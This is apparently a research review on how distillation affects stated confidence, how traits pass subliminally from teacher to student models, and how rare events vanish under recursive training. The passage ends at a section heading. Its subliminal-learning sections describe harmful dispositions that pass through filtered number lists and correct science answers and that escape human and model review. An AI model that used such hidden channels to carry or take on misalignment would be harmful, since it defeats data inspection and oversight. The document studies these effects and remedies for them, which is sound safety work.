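In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied student models that write out their reasoning and then state how confident they are. They trained these students with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. In the versions they tested, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a correct solution. This gives the student detailed feedback without requiring a larger model as the teacher.

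A model should be more confident when it can see the solution. Suppose the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gets 95% of a certain kind of chemistry question right and states 95% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student is the same model without the solution, and it learns to state 95% confidence too. Even if training doubles the student's accuracy from 20% to 40%, its confidence is 55 points too high.

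For each token, training minimizes

Σ *s*(*v*) × ln(*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*)),

where *s*(*v*) and *t*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v*, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. To simplify, treat each confidence as a single token. If the teacher gives "95%" a probability of 0.98 and "40%" a probability of 0.01, a student that divides its probability equally between the two has a penalty of 1.62. A student that copies the teacher has none. The penalty covers the confidence as well as the reasoning, so training can't improve one without also changing the other.

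Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with three propositions, which make different assumptions about how the extra information was chosen. For a question *x* and extra information *z*, *μ*(*x*) is the student's chance of being right and *μ*ₜ(*x*, *z*) is the teacher's.

1. If *z* helps predict whether the answer is right, nobody can work out *μ*ₜ(*x*, *z*) from the question alone. The best estimate under squared error is *μ*(*x*), and some error always remains. This assumes that *z* is a fair draw from everything that might accompany the question, including misleading hints.
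2. If *z* helps predict what the model will write, the teacher's distribution over possible texts has lower entropy on average than the student's. This also assumes a fair draw.
3. If someone selects *z* so that it never lowers the average chance of success on any question and raises it on some, the average of *μ*ₜ(*x*, *z*) is higher than the average of *μ*(*x*).

Only the third proposition implies overconfidence. If the hints were drawn fairly, half might raise the teacher's chance of success to 70% and half might lower it to 10%. A student that learned the average, 40%, would be calibrated. The first proposition therefore doesn't show that copied confidence must be miscalibrated, as the paper claims. The overconfidence comes from selecting helpful information. The third proposition nearly restates its assumption, but that assumption is realistic because these methods deliberately show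 the teacher correct solutions.

### Higher confidence but a smaller gap

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, two open models that were already post-trained. In one test, the models answered chemistry questions. In the other, they had to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. The teacher sees a reference solution in the first distillation method, SDFT, and one of the student's own successful attempts in the second, SDPO. The table gives average stated confidence, with the number of points it exceeded accuracy by in brackets.

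| Model and test | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen, tool use | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo, science | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

Distillation narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy in all eight cases, contrary to the paper's claim that it made overconfidence worse. Confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose more. With SDFT, for example, Qwen's accuracy on science rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, while its confidence rose by only 7.5 points. ECE also fell in every case.

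Most of the overconfidence was there before distillation. Distillation then raised confidence that was already far too high, which offset part of the benefit of better accuracy. Without a comparison run in which the teacher lacked the solution, it's hard to say how much of the rise came from the solution and how much from the rest of the training.

The paper's claim has better support on tasks the student wasn't trained on. When the researchers distilled a model with SDFT on one kind of task and tested it on the other, the gap widened in all four cases. Three of the increases were under one point, but Olmo's gap on science grew by eight points after training on tool use.

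Distillation also made Qwen worse at ranking its own answers by confidence on tool use. Before SDFT, it gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of comparisons. Afterwards it did so in 8.5%, because it stated nearly 100% confidence for almost everything. This measure gives no credit for ties, so a model that always stated 100% would score zero, while the more common ranking measure would give it 50%. The score rose in six of the eight cases, so this drop wasn't typical.

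### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning and changes only the confidence. During training, the student answers each question eight times without seeing the solution, and a program checks the answers. If three are right, the success rate is 37.5%. The researchers replace the confidence in both the student's text and the solution shown to the teacher with that number, then run distillation as usual. They repeat the measurement throughout training, so the target rises as the student improves.

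The repair reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and raised it by three points or more in three of the four tool-use tests. It improved ECE and the Brier score in all eight cases. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score the repaired model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model, test and method | ECE, unrepaired | ECE, repaired | Brier, unrepaired | Brier, repaired | Brier, constant confidence |
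|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science, SDFT | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.477 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDFT | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.320 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo, science, SDFT | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.423 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDFT | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.303 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Qwen, science, SDPO | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDPO | 0.298 | 0.133 | 0.303 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
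| Olmo, science, SDPO | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.281 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDPO | 0.314 | 0.180 | 0.308 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

In three of the four SDFT cases, the repaired model still did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. With SDPO, the repaired model beat this baseline every time, so its confidence carried useful information about individual answers. A developer wouldn't know the exact accuracy in advance, but could estimate it from a few hundred checked answers.

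Comparing only average confidence with accuracy would have hidden this. On tool use with SDFT, repaired Qwen's average confidence was within 0.7 points of its accuracy, which the paper presents as excellent alignment, yet its ECE was 0.228. The model must have been overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. The SDFT results are also imprecise, because the reported accuracies fit a test of only 68 tool-use tasks. If that is the size of the test, Qwen's improvement from 67.6% to 70.6% means it solved two more tasks.

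An alternative to the repair is reinforcement learning that penalizes miscalibrated confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the SDPO version of their repair with two such methods, RLCR and CAR. On science with Qwen, RLCR had an ECE of 0.143, almost the same as the repair's 0.141, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for the repair. Most of that difference comes from SDPO, which reached 80.6% without the repair. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with no penalty for miscalibration, is a fairer comparison for RLCR, and it reached 74.5%. By that measure, rewarding calibration lowered accuracy by about nine points. On science with Olmo, RLCR had a slightly better ECE than the repair, 0.229 against 0.241, but again lower accuracy. CAR was less accurate than RLCR in all four tests.

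The researchers also trained models on one kind of task and then on the other. After training on tool use and then science, Qwen had an ECE of 0.513 on science with SDFT and 0.126 with the repair. In the reverse order, the repaired version of Olmo overcorrected, stating 42.7% confidence on tool use while getting 67.6% right. Its Brier score was also worse than the unrepaired version's, 0.331 against 0.294. The researchers tested each model on the task it had learned last, so the results don't show whether the calibration from the first round survived the second, although the paper describes the experiment as a test of whether models forget their calibration.

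The repair depends on being able to check answers. Where there is no answer key, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how often the student agrees with the teacher that has seen the solution. This worked nearly as well in their tests, with an ECE of 0.271 for Qwen on science, compared with 0.266 using the answer key. But the student then learns to be confident in any wrong answer it shares with the teacher. The repair also can't fix a forecast about a supplier, because running the model eight times doesn't show how often suppliers fail.

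Zhang and colleagues also describe a "scaling law" in which greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Distilled Qwen models had a stated confidence of nearly 100% at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their comparison of different companies' models supports the claim less. On the same science questions, Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was 99.7%, but its accuracy was 71.9%. These companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether distillation explains the difference.

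### Teachers that are less sure of themselves

If students copy their teacher's overconfidence, making the teacher less overconfident should make the students less overconfident too. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (2026) with BERT, an older kind of language model that sorts text into categories. They retrained the teacher with a reward for spreading its probability over several categories when it was wrong or unsure. Students then learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every category.

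They also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes before the student saw them. If the teacher gives a wrong category 80% probability and the right one 10%, their rule moves 40 points from the first to the second, leaving 40% and 50%. The other categories keep their probabilities, so the student can still learn which categories the teacher treats as similar.

On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, the smaller of the two students was 80.8% accurate after ordinary distillation and 91.2% accurate with both changes. Over five datasets, average accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.5%. Retraining the teacher accounted for most of the gain, even though it made the teacher slightly less accurate. There was no gain on AG News, which has only four categories. With so few options, the teacher's probabilities give the student little information beyond the top answer.

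The students were also less confident when they were wrong. On Banking77, their average confidence in wrong answers was about 28%, compared with 75% to 86% for three other distillation methods. A model that was always unsure would also do well on this measure, so comparing its confidence in right and wrong answers is better evidence of calibration. When the researchers paired right and wrong answers from the same test, the right one had the higher confidence about 92% of the time, up from 83% with ordinary distillation. Retraining the teacher was enough to reach 90%. On AG News, students trained with one of the other methods were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, although the paper reports an improvement on every dataset.

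This is some of the better evidence that students inherit confidence from a teacher, because the students changed when the researchers changed the teacher. It isn't a clean test of inherited miscalibration, though, because the retraining also changed what the teacher conveyed about similar categories, and the main results don't include the students' calibration over all their answers.

Kim and colleagues' approach suits cases where the teacher and the student receive the same input and the teacher is overconfident. It wouldn't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues studied, where 95% confidence was right for a teacher that had the solution. In that case, the developer has to measure the student's own success rate.

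None of these four studies tested forecasts of rare events, but the same distinction applies to such forecasts. If the teacher and student both use only a supplier's public accounts, correcting the teacher's forecasts from 1% to 5% before training should help the student. If the teacher also uses private bank records, it might correctly give 20% to some suppliers and 0.5% to others that the student can't tell apart from them. A student that learns the average of those forecasts can still be calibrated. But if the company keeps only the forecasts that turned out well, it discards most cases in which a supplier with a low forecast failed. The student's training data would then include very few such failures, and its own forecasts would probably be too low.

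## Can a flaw pass through training data that never mentions it?

A language model can pick up another model's preferences, and even its attitude to risk, from training data that mentions neither. Nobody seems to have tested whether miscalibration passes this way, so the experiments below are evidence about it only by analogy. For a company like the one with the supplier forecasts, the obvious precaution would be to delete the old model's forecasts and train the new model on the rest of the old one's writing. That would prevent the new model from imitating the 1% directly, but it might still pick up the miscalibration from the remaining text.

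### Favourite animals and lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described and named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). In their main experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining numbers. The copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

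The control was another copy fine-tuned on numbers from a model with no instruction about animals. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, versus 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result in Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat different effect sizes.

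More worrying traits also passed to students, which began to give harmful answers when their teacher did, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or solutions to math problems, and when the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had other language models look for the hidden trait, but neither reliably found it.

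The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same saved weights.

### Why a small step moves the student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and further training changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student then takes a small enough training step toward matching the teacher's output, that step can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input.

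The core of the argument is short. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, with a small step size *η*, its weights change by

step = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*.

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

*d* · step = *η* |*Jd*|²,

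which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its output on that input unchanged.

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output on one input is 2*a* − *b*. The teacher and student both start with *a* and *b* at 0. Training on something else moves the teacher's weights to *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so its output on that input becomes 5. The student is then trained to match that output. One step of size 0.1 moves its weights to *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5. The distance between its weights and the teacher's falls from 3.16 to 2.5, even though *b* moved away from the teacher's value.

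The shared starting point matters because the two models' outputs then differ only as a result of the teacher's extra training, and a given change of weights affects both models' outputs in nearly the same way. If the models are unrelated, every difference between them contributes to the gap in their outputs, and the student can close that gap through changes that have nothing to do with the teacher's trait.

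The proof doesn't depend on what the trait is. If the teacher learned to give 1% forecasts in one small training step, then to a close approximation, a student's first step on the teacher's recipes would either move it closer to those forecasts or leave it where it was. But the movement could be far too small to notice. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student toward the teacher, and real training takes thousands of steps.

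### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. They trained a teacher on real digits using only the digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

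The student was trained without any digits or labels, yet it classified an average of 55% of real test digits correctly, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would get about 10%. The spare outputs carried information because they depended on the same inner layers that the teacher's training had adjusted to recognize digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that having fewer spare outputs limits how much can pass through them.

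This experiment also covers training over many steps, which the theorem doesn't. About 78% of the student's training steps had a component that improved digit recognition, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, the student still learned to match the spare outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A milder remedy, which held the student close to its original outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

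### What carries the signal in a language model

In text, a few tokens carry much of the signal that transfers a trait. A divergence token is one at which teachers with different traits, given the same preceding text, would choose different continuations. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues had found that training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, while leaving them out weakened it. In the 2026 paper's own measurements, five tokens per number sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference in the sequence's likelihood with and without the teacher's trait.

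Sometimes the frequency of certain numbers is enough to pass on part of a bias. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced each number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the biased teacher started a sequence with each number. Small Pythia models trained on the resulting sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference, and OLMo models acquired 5% to 36%.

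The trait seems to act largely as a single shift in the model's internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Blocking the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the corresponding shift directly to the model never made it name the animal, and the preference didn't transfer either.

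Workshop papers have begun to measure how much passes. König, Kazmi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, pushed teachers toward harmful behaviour by different amounts and trained students on harmless text. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 in Qwen2.5. In Llama-2 it was 0.25 to 0.32, and only once the push on the teacher passed a threshold. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to both models' weights made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. (The conference's listing of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives 2.7 and 1.8.)

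The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 98% of answers. The figure was 13% with no system prompt and 1% with one that identified the student as Qwen. A tester who used a different prompt from the one used in training could easily conclude that the preference had not passed to the student.

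Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect is a by-product of training only a small addition to the weights (low-rank fine-tuning), because it vanished when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this was wrong. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible addition named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full training also passed the preference on strongly. Repeating a small set of sequences many times worked much less well than adding new ones. The 3% result therefore gives little assurance to a developer who trains a successor on a large amount of an older model's output.

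### Correct science answers that change attitudes to risk

Lists of numbers are unusual training data. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used data much closer to that of ordinary distillation, and their students came from different model families.

They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 unfinished sentences with opposite endings, making one version more willing to accept harm to people and the other less willing. One sentence describes a clear benefit beside a low but real risk. The harm-avoiding version learned to represent the risk accurately, and the harm-accepting version learned to understate it. Other sentences concern a 2% chance of injury and a slight rise in illness. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a bias about rare events.

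The two teachers then answered more than 16,000 questions in science and related subjects and wrote out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, including the original model and a control. They trained three smaller student models on each teacher's answers and tested them on scenarios in which an AI must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. They repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

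| Teacher model | Student | Before training | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |
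| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |

The two Qwen teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the Qwen student reproduced most of their gap. Those first two gaps are at the high end, though. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two other random seeds, the gap averaged 23.2 points for the Qwen student and 19.6 for Granite, and it was clearly above zero every time.

The Mistral teachers had a much weaker influence, and Granite barely responded to them. Their own gap was 26.8 points, only a little smaller than the Qwen teachers', so the size of the gap doesn't explain the difference. How closely the models are related doesn't explain it either, because Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers but responded more to the Qwen ones.

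Granite's results also show how a developer could miss an inherited disposition. After learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, Granite avoided harm slightly more often than before, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have shown a small improvement. But the same training with answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B raised its rate of avoiding harm to 44.7%, about 17 points higher than with the harm-accepting teacher.

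The experiment measures choices, not forecasts, so a student could inherit its teacher's tolerance for harm and still be perfectly calibrated. In one scenario, faster delivery routes carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students accepted the 5% as stated. The student of the harm-accepting teacher called it statistically low and chose the faster routes, while the other thought it was too high.

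### How this fits with the need for shared weights

Cloud and colleagues' theorem shows that a shared start is enough to move a student toward its teacher, at least for one step. Their experiments suggested that a shared start is also necessary, but the theorem doesn't show this, and later experiments found weak transfer without one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students on numbers, varying what the student and teacher had in common. When the two were the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any control student was, and the probability for those students typically rose by 35 points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, only 19% of students beat every control, and the probability for those students typically rose by 0.8 points. Transfer was more reliable with on-policy distillation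 on ordinary text, which passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

Most of Tang and Yen's gaps between families are much larger than 0.8 points, probably because their students were trained on English text. Blank and colleagues explain that a teacher's trait can affect its output in two ways. Some effects, such as a slight preference for 574 over 573, are specific to one model's weights and have no meaning for an unrelated model. Others have much the same meaning for every model, and a page of scientific reasoning can contain far more of these than a list of numbers can.

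The divergence tokens in Tang and Yen's data support this reading. The harm-accepting teacher's included "round", "spread" and "highlights", and the harm-avoiding teacher's included "hold", "alone" and "outcome". Most are ordinary words in a science answer, but they also echo the 22 training sentences, which taught one teacher to round risks down and treat widely spread harm as lighter, and the other to hold a risky change. The teachers seem to have used words from their training in unrelated work. Whether these particular words influenced the students is unproven.

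An earlier set of experiments, which trained student models on answers to everyday requests, had a similar result. The answers had passed a filter designed to catch even subtle signs of the teacher's preference, but models from other families still picked it up. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators could often find traces of the preference by reading the text. So data that seems never to mention a flaw can pass it on through a pattern that only models closely related to the teacher can use, or through hints in plain language that the filter missed.

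### Filtering, rewriting and later training

Tang and Yen tried several ways to weaken the effect. First, they left the divergence tokens, about 2% of all positions, out of the training. For comparison, they instead left out the same number of positions at random.

| Student | Gap, nothing left out | Gap, random positions left out | Gap, divergence tokens left out | Reduction relative to random |
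|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 28% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 64% |

The Granite result is convincing, but the Qwen result is less so because that student's gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points across seeds even when nothing was left out. In both cases a good part of the gap remained, and the students' accuracy on science questions hardly changed.

This remedy also requires a second teacher with the opposite trait to find the divergence tokens. A company that hasn't noticed its model underestimates supplier failures has no reason to build a better-calibrated one for comparison, and if it already had such a model, it could use that as the teacher instead.

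Next, Tang and Yen had another model rewrite every answer in its own words before training. The students of the two teachers still differed in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The gap was under 4 points when Ministral was both rewriter and student, but over 26 when Granite rewrote the answers for the Qwen student. The choice of rewriter also affected the students' behavior. Answers rewritten by Ministral made the Qwen student less inclined to avoid harm, whichever teacher had written the originals. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, almost two-thirds of the words at divergence tokens were still divergence tokens.

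The gap also remained when the students trained on none of the teachers' text. With on-policy distillation, where the students wrote every answer and the teachers only scored them, it was about 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that harmful behaviour could pass to a student through on-policy distillation, and that a student picked up more of it from the teacher's full probabilities than from sampled text.

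Later training reduced the inherited difference without removing it. Tang and Yen trained students of both the harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified teacher to prefer the safer answer in each of 5,000 pairs. All four students became more likely to avoid harm. The difference due to the teacher fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. Training on the safer answers alone backfired, leaving students that avoided harm in fewer than 8% of scenarios and were worse at science than before.

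The most promising remedy was a simpler one, in which Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's. With half replaced, the Qwen student no longer differed measurably from one trained entirely on the unmodified teacher's answers. The Granite student needed three-quarters replaced. Mixing may not always work, though. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), adding trusted data brought no clear gain over the ordinary procedure. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples helped most there, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that variety strengthens the transfer.

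Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same numbers in different ways, and the numbers barely affected one student but greatly changed another. A developer therefore can't certify training data as safe by inspecting the text alone.

### An experiment with probabilities

Searches found no experiment that tests this effect with overconfidence or any other bias in stated probabilities. There are reasons to doubt that such a bias would transfer as well as a preference for owls does. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing a teacher to hold a simple preference passed it on in only one of four models, and the method failed with a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Underestimating rare events might be a general tendency to give lower numbers, or it might be many separate errors about suppliers, floods and diseases. Blank and colleagues' method offers an easy first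 check. If adding a single shift to a model's activations can make it underestimate rare events in general, the bias is more likely to transfer.

A direct test could go like this:

1. Take one model and make two teachers from it, using events whose frequencies are well documented. Train the first to state the true frequencies and the second to state a fifth of them, so that it gives 1% where the first gives 5%.
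2. Check on new subjects that the second teacher's forecasts are lower, and that the two are equally good at other things.
3. Have both teachers answer the same science questions. Keep the questions that both get right, and delete any answer that contains a probability or a word such as "likely" or "certain".
4. Train students on each set of answers, some from the same base model as the teachers and some from other families, with several random seeds for each.
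5. Ask all the students for forecasts of rare events, both with the prompt used in training and with different ones.

The last step needs far fewer questions than a test of calibration. Measuring whether a 1% forecast is right takes thousands of outcomes, but measuring whether two students give different forecasts takes none. The transfer ratio would be

*r* = (average of ln *p* for the first student − average of ln *p* for the second) / (the same difference for the teachers).

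Suppose the teachers typically give 5% and 1%, and their students give 4.5% and 3%. Then *r* = ln(4.5/3)/ln(5/1), or about 0.25, so about a quarter of the bias has passed to the students. Forecasts of 0% would need separate treatment, as they do under the log score.

Number lists would be a poor choice of training data here, even though they work well in experiments on animal preferences. A teacher that has learned to write "1%" instead of "5%" may write more 1s in its lists. Its student could pick up that habit and then state 1% more often without judging the event any less likely. To check for this, researchers could also ask the student for forecasts in words or as a choice between two bets.

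They should measure related traits as well. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits similar to their teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait itself. A student of the second teacher might give accurate forecasts but become surer of its own answers, or more willing to take risks. The guide *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* suggests a grid that compares every teacher's trait with every trait in the students, so that a general shift isn't mistaken for the inheritance of one particular flaw.

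## What happens to rare events over many generations of training on model output?

When each model trains only on the output of the one before it, rare events tend to disappear from the models' output. Mixing in enough real data largely prevents this. Searches found no study of how the probabilities that models state for rare events change across generations. The closest one tracked a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions over five rounds of training on its own output. The model became somewhat overconfident, while its accuracy hardly changed.

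### How chance removes a rare event

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities keeps the teacher's errors. Repeated copying from samples adds new ones. Suppose a model gives suppliers a probability *P* of failing and writes *n* invented cases, each ending in "failed" or "survived". The next model takes the share of failures in those cases as its own probability, writes *n* new cases, and so on:

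*n* × *P*(next) ~ Binomial(*n*, *P*).

If *P* starts at 0.1% and *n* is 1,000, each set of cases contains one failure on average. The chance that the first set contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model and every later one give failure a probability of 0%.

Across many separate lineages, the event's average probability stays at 0.1%, because its expected share of each sample equals the probability the previous model gave it. But after ten generations almost every model has the wrong probability. About 84% of lineages have lost the event, and the other 16% give it an average probability of about 0.63%. If the process runs long enough, 99.9% of lineages end at 0% and the rest end at 100%.

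Overall diversity shrinks much more slowly. One way to measure it is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the model have different endings, which is 2*P*(1 − *P*). Since the next model's probability *P*′ has an average of *P* and a variance of *P*(1 − *P*)/*n*,

average of 2*P*′(1 − *P*′) = 2*P*(1 − *P*) × (1 − 1/*n*).

The same factor applies when there are more than two possible outcomes. With *n* at 1,000, diversity falls by 0.1% per generation and takes about 690 generations to halve. The rare event is more likely than not to be gone after two generations, when a developer who monitored only overall diversity would see almost no change.

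Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast such events disappear. If an event occurs *m* times in the original data, the chance that it survives *k* generations is at least

1 − exp(−*m* × *g*ₖ),

where *g*₁ = 1 and each later *g* is 1 − exp(−the previous *g*). For rare events in a large data set, the true chance is close to this bound:

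| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget an event is roughly proportional to *m*, the number of times it occurs in the original data, so Suresh and colleagues expect frequent words to last for a very large number of generations. Because the risk depends on this count rather than on frequency, the events at risk are those that occur only a handful of times. An event with a probability of 0.1% is in little danger if it occurs a million times in the original data.

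Something similar happens to numerical forecasts. If each generation fits a normal distribution to *n* samples from the last, the spread shrinks to nothing over a number of generations roughly proportional to *n*. The tails become too thin long before that.

### Sampling settings that leave out unlikely words

Developers often generate text with settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Under top-p sampling at 0.95, a model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If it gives "survived" a probability of 99% and "failed" 1%, "survived" reaches the threshold alone, and the model never writes "failed". Failures therefore disappear in the first generation of every lineage. Generating more cases reduces the risk of losing rare events by chance, but it doesn't bring back tokens that the settings exclude.

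Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, has a more gradual effect. At a temperature of 0.7, an event with a probability of 1% appears in 0.14% of generated cases. If the next model learns that frequency and generates text at the same temperature, the event appears in about 0.0085% of its cases.

### Experiments with language models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known under the name model collapse. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. It attributes collapse to chance, to models that are too simple to represent the data, and to training that fits the data imperfectly.

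In the language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average log score per token, where lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the increase was minor.

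Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a very high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. So the models lost real rare content and gained new errors. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to chance, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and therefore drops unlikely wording even with unlimited data.

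Standard scores can miss the early stages of collapse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for ten generations. After three, the entropy of its predictions had fallen from 3.48 to 2.12, but its perplexity on real text had improved from 30.9 to 25.2. By the tenth generation, perplexity had reached 208. With 10% real data in the training mix, perplexity ended at 29.7, slightly better than at the start, but entropy was still only 2.21. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this drop in entropy. Lower entropy isn't necessarily overconfidence, and Zhang doesn't report calibration for the text models. In the experiments with image classifiers, poor calibration often appeared late, after entropy had fallen.

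Counting rare items can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

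### Keeping real data

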